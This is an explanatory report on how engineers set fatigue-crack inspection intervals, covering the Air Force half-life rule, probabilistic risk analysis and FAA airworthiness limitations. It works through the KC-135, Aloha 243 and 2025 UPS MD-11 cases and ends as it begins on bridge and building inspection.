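- **Method.** A crack at a bad angle for an ultrasonic probe will be at the same bad angle next year. Changing the method usually helps, but the F-111's flaw got past three.
- **Habit and expectation.** The Federal Highway Administration found that inspectors who notice small defects on one bridge tend to notice them on others, so the rest probably keep missing them too. An inspector who found nothing last year also has less reason to look hard this year.

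A crack too small to notice at one inspection may have grown enough to be obvious at the next. This helps inspectors much less when a crack lengthens suddenly, as at Memphis, or is hidden from view.

### Drones and automated analysis

A drone can film places that are hard to reach, but someone still has to notice the crack in the video. Michael Baker International flew a drone past the Memphis tie in May 2019, and the fracture is visible in the video, but nobody reported it for another two years.

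Tests at Purdue also suggest that drones don't eliminate differences in performance between inspectors. Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* describes four inspections in which people flew a drone around the same specimens and 19 in which they examined drone images at a desk. Performance again varied widely among inspectors.

Software could examine every image to the same standard, but it has to be trained on examples, and real cracks are scarce. Lindgren points out that engineers usually modify or replace a part before it has produced many. He trained a small neural network on artificial data sets of 50 to 14,000 points, and its average error fell with more data and less noise. With small data sets, however, the network occasionally made very large errors even when the data contained no noise, and in an inspection such an error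 could mean missing a large crack.

The Air Force Research Laboratory uses software to assist inspectors and leaves the final decision to them. For composite wing and fuselage skins, one program searches the ultrasonic scans made at the factory and marks suspicious areas for an inspector to judge. This saves a great deal of time on large parts. But if the inspector examines only the marked areas, he or she can dismiss false alarms but can't find defects the program missed.

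## How the inspection interval is calculated and made mandatory

Engineers who know how fast a crack grows and what size inspectors can find still have to choose a margin before they can write a schedule. The US Air Force uses a factor of two. The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) gives the rule as two formulas:

first inspection = ½ × (life from the assumed initial flaw to the critical size)

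repeat interval = ½ × (life from the detectable size to the critical size)

The second formula starts from the detectable size because an inspection can miss a smaller crack. When an inspection finds nothing, the engineer assumes that a crack just under that size remains and restarts the calculation from there.

The Air Force requires this kind of structure to survive two design lifetimes with the assumed flaw, so the first inspection should fall due no earlier than the planned retirement date, and ideally neither formula would ever be needed. Most aircraft need inspections anyway. A full-scale fatigue test may reveal a weak spot that the analysis missed, or crews may fly the aircraft harder than its designers expected. The Air Force also often keeps aircraft beyond their planned lives, and problems with materials or manufacturing sometimes emerge late.

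### A schedule for the aluminium panel

The crack in the illustrative aluminium panel takes about 147,100 cycles to grow from a half-length of 1.27 mm to the critical 19.9 mm. The first inspection is due by half that number, about 73,550 cycles.

Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack with a half-length of 6.35 mm (12.7 mm from tip to tip), the size AFLCMC assigns to a hand-held eddy-current probe on a tightly curved aluminium surface. By the growth formula, such a crack becomes critical after 7,015 × (12.55 − 7.09), or about 38,300 cycles, so repeat inspections are due at half that interval, every 19,150 cycles.

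The assumed crack has a half-length of 3.2 mm at the first inspection and 4.5 mm at the second, and inspectors may well miss it both times. They should be able to find it at the third inspection, at 6.8 mm, or the fourth, at 11.4 mm. The early inspections are still worth doing because they protect against a crack that started larger or is growing faster than assumed.

A better instrument lengthens the interval considerably:

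| Reliably detectable half-length (mm) | Inspection | Cycles left to critical size | Repeat interval (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.35 | Hand-held probe, tight curve | 38,300 | 19,150 |
| 3.18 | Hand-held probe, flat surface | 74,800 | 37,400 |
| 2.54 | Hand-held probe on a flat surface, guided by a straight edge | 89,500 | 44,700 |
| 2.00 | A hypothetical better method | 107,100 | 53,600 |

With a detectable half-length of 2 mm, the panel needs only two inspections in 147,100 cycles instead of four, and the assumed crack is large enough to find at both. But an Air Force maintenance programme can't adopt the 2 mm figure without evidence, normally from detection trials, because AFLCMC requires it for any size below those it recommends.

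### What the factor of two covers

If cracks grow as calculated, the factor of two normally gives inspectors two chances to find a crack after it becomes detectable and before it becomes critical. If each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, inspectors miss 1% of such cracks. The factor also allows for some error in the predicted growth rate. A crack that grows almost twice as fast as predicted will still be inspected once before it becomes critical, but inspectors will miss 10% of these cracks.

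The Air Force requires a larger margin when inspections are less thorough. According to AFGROW, structure that relies on a visual check during a walk around the aircraft every ten flights must survive five of those intervals with the damage unrepaired. Structure that relies on a detailed depot inspection every quarter of a lifetime must survive two intervals.

A factor of two does not cover some errors, such as the two- to sixfold difference in crack growth between the tank tests of two Comets. A larger factor would have covered that difference, but no factor helps if nobody inspects the place where the crack is, or if the inspection method cannot detect it there.

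Changes in use can also reduce the margin. Suppose new missions raise the panel's everyday stress range by 20%. The crack growth rate varies with the cube of the stress range, so it rises by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.73, and the 38,300 cycles fall to about 22,200. If inspectors keep to the old interval of 19,150 cycles, they are sure of only one chance to find a detectable crack. They get a second only if the crack became detectable within about 3,000 cycles before an inspection, which would happen about 16% of the time. On the same assumptions about detection, the share of cracks that inspectors miss rises from 1% to nearly 9%.

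This calculation assumes that the worst load stays the same. If the stress at limit load also rises by 20%, the critical half-length falls from 19.9 to 13.8 mm, and a detectable crack has only about 16,400 cycles left. That is shorter than the inspection interval, so about one crack in seven would grow from detectable to critical between inspections.

### Revising the schedule for the T-38

The remedy is to recalculate the interval. For the panel, a 20% rise in the everyday stress range alone would shorten the repeat interval to about 11,100 cycles. If the limit-load stress rose too, the interval would be about 8,200 cycles. When the training command changed how it flew the T-38 trainer, nobody told the engineers responsible for the aircraft, so they could not recalculate its intervals.

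The Air Force now requires each aircraft programme to track how crews use individual aircraft. If an aircraft has flown harder or more gently than planned, engineers redraw its crack growth curve and move its inspections earlier or later. Two aircraft of the same type and age can therefore have different inspection dates.

Many aircraft change roles during their lives, so engineers need a common unit for their flying hours. According to a US Air Force Academy presentation by Stanfield, the T-38 team converts each aircraft's history into equivalent hours of severe use. For example, if severe flying grows cracks twice as fast as gentle flying, an aircraft with 2,000 severe hours and 3,000 gentle ones has 3,500 equivalent severe hours. Since 2010 the team has taken apart more than 30 wings and two fuselages and found about 1,700 fatigue cracks. Comparing the sizes of these cracks with the equivalent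 hours tests whether the predicted growth curve is right.

Even a closely studied aircraft can crack somewhere unexpected. By spring 2017, the Air Force had flown the T-38 for more than half a century, and the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) had worked for several decades on keeping it in service. That spring, a crew chief found a large crack in one of a T-38's longerons, the strong members that run along the fuselage. Aerospace Testing International reports that the Air Force grounded the whole fleet and completed visual inspections within four days. According to SwRI (2025), the crack was near the cockpit, and SwRI engineers then used damage-tolerance and risk analyses to help work out a better inspection schedule.

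### The risk on the next flight

The half-life rule gives an inspection schedule but not a probability of failure. In *Probabilistic Fail-Safe structural risk analyses*, a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, Grooteman (2020) calls the usual safety factors "quite arbitrary, although historically successful". In Grooteman's view, they usually make the schedule too cautious but leave the actual level of safety unknown.

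A probabilistic analysis replaces each single assumed value with a range of values and their likelihoods. A program picks a starting crack size at random from the expected range, then speeds up or slows down the growth curve to allow for variation in loads and material. This gives the crack's size at each planned inspection. The program looks up the chance of detecting a crack that size and draws a random number to decide whether the inspector finds it. If inspectors miss the crack at every inspection and it reaches critical size before the aircraft is retired, the program counts a failure.

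The results of a very large number of such runs give the single-flight failure probability, the chance that an aircraft that has survived so far will fail on its next flight. Under the Air Force's structural integrity standard, MIL-STD-1530, a probability of up to one in 10 million is acceptable for long-term operation, and anything above one in 100,000 is unacceptable. A fleet of 500 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year would lose about one aircraft every 67 years at the lower probability and three every two years at the higher one.

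Unlike the half-life rule, this takes account of how common the cracks are, as a simplified calculation for the panel shows. Suppose each aircraft has one such panel, one panel in 100 starts with the assumed crack, and without inspections the cracked panels would fail at ages spread evenly over 20,000 flights. The average risk in that period would be 1/100 × 1/20,000, or five in 10 million per flight, which is five times the Air Force's limit. One inspection that finds 90% of the cracks would cut the risk to half the limit, and a second, independent one would cut it to a twentieth of the limit. But if every panel started with the crack, the risk after two inspections would still be five times the limit. The half-life rule gives the same inspection schedule in both cases.

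In Grooteman's example, the risk becomes noticeable at around 4,500 flight hours, when the fastest-growing cracks approach critical size. An inspection at 5,200 hours removes many of the large cracks and the risk drops, then climbs again as smaller ones grow. After four inspections it falls to zero at about 6,800 hours, because inspectors have found every crack that has not already caused a failure. Even with all four inspections, the risk is in the standard's middle band for part of this period, and that band calls for further action such as repairs or limits on flying. An inspection much before 5,200 hours would have been almost useless because the cracks were still too small to find.

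The method's results depend heavily on the growth curve, the severity of the loads, the variation in the material and the range of starting crack sizes, and much less on toughness. The starting sizes are the hardest to establish. Engineers usually infer them by running the growth calculation backwards from large cracks, but Grooteman warns that the inferred sizes are often unrealistic because the calculation models tiny cracks poorly. Grooteman's alternative starts from the ages at which parts would fail and works back only as far as the detectable crack size, so engineers can check it against what inspectors find.

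The *Aircraft Structural Reliability and Risk Analysis Handbook* (Tuegel, 2020) works through examples for the Air Force. They begin with variation in toughness alone, then add initial damage, the highest stress in each flight and, finally, inspections. The handbook also covers uncertainty about the probability distributions. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a limit of one in 10 million, because the result depends on extremely rare combinations of cracks and loads, for which there are few data.

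The Air Force uses the probabilistic method alongside the half-life rule. A risk analysis is mandatory for new military aircraft. On aircraft already in service, the half-life intervals normally continue until retirement, but if a risk analysis shows that they no longer keep the risk acceptable, the Air Force replaces them, usually with shorter ones. The analysis can also show that inspection is no longer enough and the part needs replacing.

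Civil regulators make less use of probabilistic calculations. The FAA normally expects a calculation with fixed values. It allows a probabilistic one for structure with several load-carrying members if the manufacturer can use statistics from tests or service to show that loss of the aircraft is extremely improbable.

### From the calculation to a legal duty

An airliner's inspection schedule begins with section 25.571 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US rule on damage tolerance and fatigue. The rule requires the manufacturer to evaluate all structure that could contribute to a catastrophic failure.

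The manufacturer first lists the principal structural elements, the parts that carry a significant share of the loads and whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The FAA's examples include wing spars, pressure bulkheads, door and window frames, engine mounts, and the skin around openings, where the Comet's cracks began. For each element, engineers work out where cracks are likely and calculate their growth, much as for the panel. The FAA lets them use average material properties, so the inspection interval must allow for metal that cracks faster than average.

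The inspection threshold, the age at which the first inspection is due, depends on the type of structure. Since 1998 the FAA has required manufacturers to base the threshold on crack growth from likely initial defects if a part has no backup. The same rule covers duplicated structure, such as the Boeing 707 tail at Lusaka, if normal maintenance might not reveal a broken member in time. If normal maintenance would reveal the break, the manufacturer may instead set the threshold by dividing the life found in a fatigue test by a safety factor.

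Engineers can't calculate the growth of corrosion and accidental damage nearly as well as that of fatigue cracks, so for these the FAA relies mainly on comparison with inspections that have worked on earlier aircraft. A review board usually makes the comparison before a new model enters service. Manufacturers may also set up a corrosion programme, which aims to keep damage local and shallow enough between inspections for mechanics to grind it away within permitted limits.

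The results become binding through the Airworthiness Limitations section of the maintenance instructions that the manufacturer must supply with the aircraft. This section lists the inspections and replacement times needed to prevent a catastrophic fatigue failure, along with a limit on the aircraft's total life. Another rule, section 91.403(c), forbids operating the aircraft without complying with these limitations. The airline writes them into its maintenance programme, which sets out what mechanics must inspect and when. If the airline's experience suggests that a different interval would be suitable, it can propose one, but it needs the FAA's approval before using it.

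### When the limitations change

If a manufacturer discovers years later that the original intervals were too long, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that applies to aircraft already in service.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; MHI RJ Aviation ULC* (2026), a proposal published in March, concerns 589 US-registered regional jets from a family originally developed by Bombardier. A new damage-tolerance analysis had shown that some structures needed stricter inspections than the manufacturer first assumed. The manufacturer changed four limitations and added four more. Under the proposal, each airline would have 30 days from the directive's effective date to revise its maintenance programme. The FAA estimates that this revision would take 90 hours and cost $7,650 per airline, excluding the inspections themselves.

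This process is slow. The manufacturer revised its manual in June 2024, Canada's aviation authority issued its directive in May 2025, and the FAA published its proposal ten months after that. Airlines can adopt stricter inspections voluntarily in the meantime, but those that don't must rely on the safety margin in the old schedule.

An airline may also be unable to carry out a new inspection as written if it has repaired or modified the area to be inspected. It must then ask the FAA to approve an alternative. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), an April 2026 proposal, would require operators of certain 757-200s to carry out an inspection or check their maintenance records. The proposal was prompted by a crack found during a structural inspection of a modified 757. The crack was in a fuselage frame, and the aircraft had an Air Cargo Equipment cargo-loading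 system in its forward hold.

Such revisions are routine. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Tighter Falcon 7X Airworthiness Limits for 161 US Jets* that in November 2026 the FAA proposed giving operators of Falcon 7X and 8X business jets 90 days to adopt the latest revision of the jets' airworthiness limitations. The public can comment until 21 December.

### Why landing gear still retires by age

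The FAA counts landing gear among the principal structural elements, but it is also the standard example of a part that may be designed for a safe life instead of damage tolerance, mostly because its critical crack is so small. Designers usually make the main parts from very strong steel and load them heavily, to keep the gear light and small enough to fold away. If such a part has a toughness of 60 MPa√m and a stress of 1,000 MPa at limit load, a half-round surface crack (Y = 0.7) becomes critical when it is about 2.3 mm deep and 4.7 mm long. The Air Force assumes that magnetic particle inspection in service reliably finds only cracks of 6.4 mm or more. The crack would become critical before inspectors could count on finding it, so the half-life formula gives no usable repeat interval. Landing gear also often has no second member to take over the load.

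For a safe-life part, the FAA wants the test specimen to include any coating or treatment that protects the part from corrosion, because some of these shorten fatigue life. The manufacturer also has to consider whether stress corrosion, accidental damage or a manufacturing defect could start a crack. Replacement ages go into the same Airworthiness Limitations section as the inspections, and a directive can change either. The 2026 proposal for the regional jets covers safe-life limits as well as structural inspections.

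### Proposed changes to section 25.571

In January 2015 the FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee to recommend changes to the damage-tolerance and fatigue rules. A working group that included manufacturers and airlines delivered a broad report in June 2018, then took on three further questions, including how to set inspections for a part with several cracks. Neighbouring cracks can make each other grow faster, so a schedule based on one crack may leave too long between inspections. The FAA had seen multiple cracks in aircraft in service and was concerned that manufacturers' analyses did not always allow for them.

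The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group* (2023) recommended leaving the rule unchanged but adding to the FAA's guidance a definition of crack interaction and a sentence noting that cracking can involve several sites and eventually include interaction. It advised against adding examples of vulnerable structures or acceptable calculations. Some members objected that this was too little detail to resolve the FAA's concerns. The group also disagreed on whether the guidance on repeat intervals needed to be clearer, so it recommended no change to that guidance. Manufacturers therefore still have some freedom in how they derive the interval, whereas the Air Force prescribes one half.

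The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September, lists no proposal devoted to section 25.571. The FAA did propose a wider revision of its airliner design standards on 26 June and took comments until 24 September. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* describes changes to cabins, aircraft systems and engine controls, but mentions none to the fatigue rules.

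## When the inspection plan assumes the wrong failure: widespread cracking and the 2025 MD-11 crash

The half-life rule sets an inspection interval for one crack in a part that engineers have already identified as dangerous. But cracks in an ageing aircraft may grow at dozens of neighbouring holes at once, or a part that nobody considered dangerous may break and overload one that is. In either case, an operator can lose the aircraft even if mechanics complete every inspection on time.

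### How a 1 mm crack can defeat a backup

A fail-safe structure needs sound metal next to any part that breaks. If a wing's lower skin is made of several long planks side by side and one snaps, its neighbours take over the load. Their stress rises, most of all close to the break, so a crack in them that was harmless before may become critical.

For example, suppose the skin carries 200 MPa at limit load and has a toughness of 28 MPa√m, and one plank has a 1 mm crack at the edge of a 6 mm fastener hole. Because the hole concentrates stress, the geometry factor Y is about 2. K is then 2 × 200 × √(π × 0.001), or about 22 MPa√m, so the plank holds. If the adjacent plank snaps and raises the stress by half, K rises to about 34 MPa√m and the cracked plank snaps too, even though the wing could have survived either the broken plank or the small crack alone.

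Engineers call this condition widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks together remove the structure's damage tolerance. The cracks may all be in one part, such as along a row of rivet holes in a cabin joint, or in several parts that back each other up. Lincoln recommends much the same analysis for both. For the row of rivet holes, Lincoln is more interested in the condition of the crack stopper, a strap or frame that halts a long tear, than in when the cracks will join up. If the stopper and the metal around it have also cracked, the tear can run past it.

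### What the Air Force found inside old tankers

The Air Force learned how early this can happen from the KC-135 tanker, whose lower wing skins were made of a brittle alloy and were highly stressed. When it replaced the skins on some of the most heavily used aircraft, engineers took six of the old wings apart and measured the cracks. Computer analysis had shown that if one piece of skin failed, the stress would rise significantly at about twenty fastener holes. A 1 mm crack at any one of them would then reduce the wing's strength to well below limit load.

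R. Meadows, an Air Force analyst in Oklahoma, worked from 245 cracks that were each at least 1.27 mm long. The more worrying finding was 29 pairs of cracks. In each pair, if a crack of at least 1.27 mm suddenly spread, it would set off a second crack that might be only 0.25 mm long. Meadows estimated that such a pair took an average of between 10,709 and 15,441 flight hours to develop. The wing's fail-safety began to decline at about 11,000 hours, and by the time the fleet reached 13,000 hours, Meadows expected it to have lost at least one aircraft and perhaps as many as fourteen.

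After wings lasted about 55,000 hours in its fatigue tests, the Air Force had chosen to replace the skins at 13,000 hours, a margin slightly above the usual safe-life factor of four. But the tests only measured how long an intact wing would last. A wing lost the ability to survive the loss of a piece of skin much sooner.

Engineers later found cracks lined up along a wing joint on an aircraft with 11,558 hours, and Boeing calculated that the joint would have failed at 70% of limit load. When a VC-135B, a passenger version with 12,400 hours, came in for new skins in December 1976, mechanics found that a main member of its rear spar had broken through and the skin beside it had cracked. Wings with only 8,000 to 10,000 hours had more widespread damage than the ones Meadows had studied, so even the range of one to fourteen losses may have been too low. The Air Force brought the replacement forward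 to between 8,000 and 9,000 hours and restricted the flying of aircraft above 8,500 hours. It completed the programme without losing an aircraft.

More frequent inspection would have been a poor substitute. Even a rotating eddy-current probe inside the bolt hole works only for cracks of 1.3 mm or more. An inspection is also less likely to find every crack when there are many. If a wing has ten cracks and an inspection has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%.

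Lincoln therefore prefers to estimate the onset of widespread damage as a probability. For the C-5A transport, the Air Force assumed a one-in-1,000 chance of sudden damage from an outside source. The combined risk stays within the usual limit of one in 10 million per flight only if the damaged aircraft has no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. By this definition, widespread fatigue damage begins when small cracks raise the chance of failure above that level. Lincoln warns that even the best analysis gives only a rough date. Inspectors should try to confirm it, although the cracks they need to find are tiny.

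### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Airliner cabins had the same problem. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet (5.5 m) of its upper fuselage tore away. Escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people aboard. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 15,000 more than Boeing had planned for, and most were short hops between islands.

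In its 1989 accident report, the NTSB traced the failure to a lap joint, where two sheets of cabin skin overlap. Boeing both glued and riveted these joints on early 737s, but the glue was unreliable. Where it failed, the rivets took on load that Boeing had expected the glue to carry, and fatigue cracks grew from one rivet hole after another along the joint.

Boeing had designed the cabin to survive a 40-inch (1 m) crack. Straps inside the skin were meant to turn a long tear sideways, opening a flap that would let the air out without destroying the fuselage. The design works when the metal ahead of the tear is sound. On the Aloha aircraft, the small cracks joined into a tear that the straps could not contain.

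The required inspections also left out the joint that failed. In 1987 the FAA had ordered airlines to check early 737s with eddy-current probes, but only at some of the joints Boeing had recommended checking. The NTSB mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and listed the FAA's narrow order as a contributing factor. A passenger told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding.

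### A limit on the whole aircraft

US regulators concluded that airlines could not manage this kind of damage by inspection alone. In 1998 the FAA added guidance on preventing widespread fatigue damage within an airliner's design service goal, the life its designers had planned for. But airlines can fly aircraft well beyond that goal, as Aloha had, so a rule that took effect in January 2011 introduced a limit of validity, a maximum number of flights or hours for the whole aircraft.

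Under the FAA's guidance, the manufacturer must use evidence from full-scale fatigue tests to show that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely before the limit. If a joint would develop this damage earlier, airlines have to replace or modify it at a fixed age. Inspections can supplement this work where practical, but the FAA does not allow a manufacturer to rely on them alone. US airlines may not fly an aircraft past its limit unless the FAA has approved a higher one based on new evidence.

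The name refers to the engineering data behind the maintenance programme. An aircraft past the limit may still be sound, but nobody has shown that the programme would keep it safe. In practice, the limit brings back part of the safe-life method, retirement by age, for damage that inspectors can't reliably find.

A limit of validity works only if engineers know which structure could develop the damage and how that structure is loaded. On the MD-11, engineers misjudged what could break the engine mount and how well its backup would work.

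### The bearing in the engine mount

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. As the nose came up, the left engine tore off the wing together with its pylon, the structure that holds the engine under the wing. The burning engine and pylon passed over the fuselage. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the aircraft climbed only about 30 feet before it hit a warehouse roof and then other buildings. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died of injuries 51 days later.

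The rear of the pylon hangs from the wing by two lugs, which are thick metal rings mounted one behind the other. A single steel bearing sits inside both, and a bolt through the bearing connects them to a fork on the wing. The bearing has a ball that turns inside a collar, called the race, so the joint can move slightly as the loads change. In the original design, the race had a groove around its inner surface for grease.

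Rohr, which supplied the pylon, carried out the damage-tolerance analysis when the MD-11 was new. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that Rohr classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements. This had some logic, because if the race breaks, the ball, the bolt and both lugs are still there, and the engine stays on.

A broken race can still destroy the lugs, though more slowly. Once the race splits in two, the halves slide outwards and the lugs no longer share the load evenly, so they can bend and crack. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness at the May 2026 hearing conceded that the bearing should have been a principal structural element for this reason.

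### Five early failures

Mechanics had been finding broken races since 2002. AVweb's *Guest Post* by Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, lists the ages of five of the aircraft. The table adds Aviation Week's reports of the damage.

| Date | Flights made | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race broken in two, one lug bent |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | Race broken |
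| September 2007 | 6,058 | Race broken, one lug cracked |
| October 2008 | 11,172 | Race broken |
| February 2009 | 13,650 | Race broken |
| November 2025 (the crash) | 21,043 | Race broken, both lugs broken |

In the 2002 case, the bent lug left a gap of about 0.8 mm between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's maker in 1997, told the operator to replace the bearing at once and the whole mount at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no sign that Boeing treated the event as a safety issue, and the company no longer has the analysis it made at the time.

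The September 2007 case was the clearest warning because the lug had cracked on an aircraft with barely 6,000 flights. The crack was too deep to grind out, so Boeing recommended replacing the mount. This time it referred the event to its internal safety board, which concluded that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. Boeing gave the FAA three reasons, all of which look weak in hindsight.

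Boeing's first reason was that a crack in a lug would show "practically no growth". Such a calculation depends on the loads, so if Boeing used those for a joint with an intact bearing, the result was of little use for predicting crack growth in a lug whose bearing had already broken.

Boeing also argued that if one lug failed, the other would hold. Like the 707's tail at Lusaka, the mount was fail-safe in theory. But the two lugs were the same age and held the same broken bearing, so whatever damaged one was likely to be damaging the other.

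Finally, Boeing pointed to general and detailed visual inspections. Mechanics did each type every 60 months, on alternating schedules, so someone should have looked at the mount every 30 months. UPS's programme instead called for both inspections every 72 months. On the aircraft that crashed, mechanics had completed both by the same day in October 2021, so the next were not due until 2027.

These inspections were also unlikely to reveal a crack. The bearing is deep inside the mount, so a mechanic can see a broken race only if the pieces have slid far enough to stick out beyond the lugs. Mechanics last lubricated the pylon's bearings 17 days before the crash.

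### What Boeing told the airlines

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and wrote to operators in May 2008. It sent a service letter, which is for routine information, rather than a service bulletin, which would have signalled a more serious problem. Boeing described one broken bearing in the letter but did not mention that a lug had cracked, and it told operators that their existing inspections were sufficient.

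Within nine months, Boeing heard of three more bearing failures. One was on a UPS aircraft, and another had bent a lug. Boeing revised the letter in February 2011. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the new version covered four broken races on three aircraft and explained how to check for a protruding race. Boeing again said the failure would not endanger a flight and again left out the damage to the lugs. It recommended the new bearing when an old one wore out, but airlines could still fit another of the old type.

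UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to act. When investigators asked about the 2011 letter, a mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained the aircraft for UPS, said "I have never heard of that until now," according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026).

### Moving the inspection from 19,900 to 29,260 flights

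Because the lugs were principal structural elements, they did have a mandatory detailed inspection, using instruments that can find cracks. The first was due at 19,900 flights. In 2014, Aviation Week reports, Boeing asked the FAA to approve later first inspections for 104 MD-11 parts, including the lugs. The new threshold for the lugs was 29,260 flights (29,200 in the NTSB's preliminary report). The purpose was to let airlines combine more of their major maintenance tasks and keep the aircraft out of service for less time, according to Funk (2026) in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*.

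Boeing supported the request with a fatigue-life calculation based on data from the MD-11's certification, and the FAA approved it. That data presumably described lugs with an intact bearing, because nobody knew about the bearing problem when the aircraft was certified in 1990. By 2014, better evidence was available from aircraft in service. All five failures in the table had occurred before 14,000 flights, and the new threshold was nearly five times the age of the aircraft with the cracked lug. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the hearing that seemingly nobody had looked at these failures when the threshold was changed. An FAA witness replied that the agency relies on the applicant for the supporting data.

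The aircraft crashed at 21,043 flights, 1,143 after the original threshold and 8,217 before the new one. The old schedule might well have prevented the accident. A close inspection of the lugs generally means removing the engine, which would have given mechanics a much better view of a broken race. But if all the damage developed within the last 1,143 flights, the inspection would have found nothing. The original threshold was also too late for the bearing itself, because on five other aircraft the race had broken at least 6,000 flights before the inspection was due.

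### What the wreckage showed

The NTSB's laboratory found that fatigue cracks had started all the way around the groove in the race. They had grown through about 75% of the broken surface before the rest snapped.

Each lug had broken in two places. Investigators found fatigue cracks at both breaks in the rear lug and at one in the front lug, where the other break was caused by overload alone. So fatigue had already weakened the front lug, which Boeing expected to hold the engine if the rear lug failed.

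UPS then inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found displaced races on three of them. *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) also reports that the race had moved out of its bore on all three. Aviation Week describes these races as fractured. NTSB staff more cautiously called them "migrated", but according to Boeing's 2011 letter, migration is the visible sign that a race has broken completely. Inspectors also found a displaced race on a DC-10, the older aircraft from which the MD-11 was developed.

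### Ten failures in two sets of files

Investigators found ten earlier failures of this bearing on MD-11s. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA. Two appeared in both sets of reports, and one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, appeared in neither. Boeing had formally reviewed just two as possible safety issues.

Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch that follows up such reports, explained to the hearing why four reports of broken bearings in 14 years had not prompted the agency to look for a trend. The FAA receives more than 20,000 reports a year about Boeing aircraft, according to Rosenblatt's *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*. It looks for a trend when something happens about 100 times a year, such as smoke in the cockpit. The bearing reports would also have been hard to search for, because airlines enter part names and codes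 inconsistently, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

A filter that counts reports works badly for a small fleet. McDonnell Douglas built only 200 MD-11s, so ten known failures amount to 5% of them. The true share was probably higher. A few weeks of deliberate searching at one airline turned up three more cases among 26 aircraft, or 12%, whereas the ten earlier reports came from the whole fleet over more than two decades.

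Even the FAA's complete file on the 2007 case might not have shown that a lug had cracked. Boeing's explanation to the agency referred to an analysis of lug cracks, but Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that information about an actual crack never entered the review process. She said the decision might have been different if it had.

### How the companies and the FAA explain it

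Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. Scott Hirsch, who oversees fleet operations at Boeing, could not explain how his predecessors had decided which failures to report, because the records are incomplete. He said all of the failures would be reportable today.

Boeing also told the hearing that the MD-11's designers had not considered a pylon separating completely from the wing (Godlewski, *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component*). That is surprising, because it had already happened to a DC-10 eleven years before the MD-11 was certified. In 1979 American Airlines Flight 191 lost its left engine and pylon on takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators blamed improper maintenance rather than the bearing, but the accident had shown that losing a pylon could cause a fatal crash.

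In documents that the NTSB released on 1 July 2026, UPS argues that it relied on Boeing, and that Boeing had called the problem harmless and the existing inspections adequate. Boeing added the check for a protruding race to the maintenance manual, which describes how to do a task, but not to the planning document, which sets out the tasks an airline has to schedule. Neither Boeing's schedule nor UPS's would have led to a replacement before the bearing broke. "It would have flown to failure," said David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering.

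The argument is reasonable about the lugs, because Boeing had not told UPS about the damage to them. It is less convincing about the bearing, because UPS had seen one break on its own aircraft and had a letter describing what to look for. Chris Hentz, a vice president at the maintenance company, says that UPS asked mechanics to check the area only for corrosion. He also complains that Boeing's letter contradicted itself by calling the inspections sufficient while recommending changes to them. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told the Associated Press that all four organisations had some part in missing the problem.

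The sequence of physical failures is fairly well established: the race broke, the lugs cracked from fatigue, and the engine came off. When the NTSB closed the hearing, it had not yet determined the probable cause, including how much each organisation contributed. It is also studying why the aircraft failed to climb on its two remaining engines. UPS maintains that the crash was inevitable once the pylon separated, but the NTSB has not endorsed that view. In its closing remarks, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish the final report by May 2027.

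The FAA grounded all MD-11s within days of the crash and let them return to service in May 2026. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s, but UPS had already retired its fleet. Airlines must now inspect the mounts more often and replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, which in effect makes the bearing a safe-life part. That limit is about two-thirds of the age at which the earliest of the five failures was found.

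## Fixed inspection schedules for bridges and buildings, and the Surfside collapse

Most owners of bridges and apartment blocks have them inspected on a fixed schedule, because an owner usually has only one structure of its kind and can't test it to destruction. An inspector visits a bridge every two years, or an engineer surveys a building when it is 30 years old, and neither date is based on a crack-growth calculation. With aircraft, engineers can compare a faulty MD-11 with others of the same design, and a manufacturer can fatigue-test one airframe on behalf of a whole fleet.

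### Why the calendar sets the date

The loads, the rate at which damage grows and the critical amount of damage are hard to establish for a bridge or a building. Airlines log every flight, but few cities record the weight of each truck that crosses a bridge. Even the structure's own weight can be uncertain, because road crews add asphalt and residents add paving and planters.

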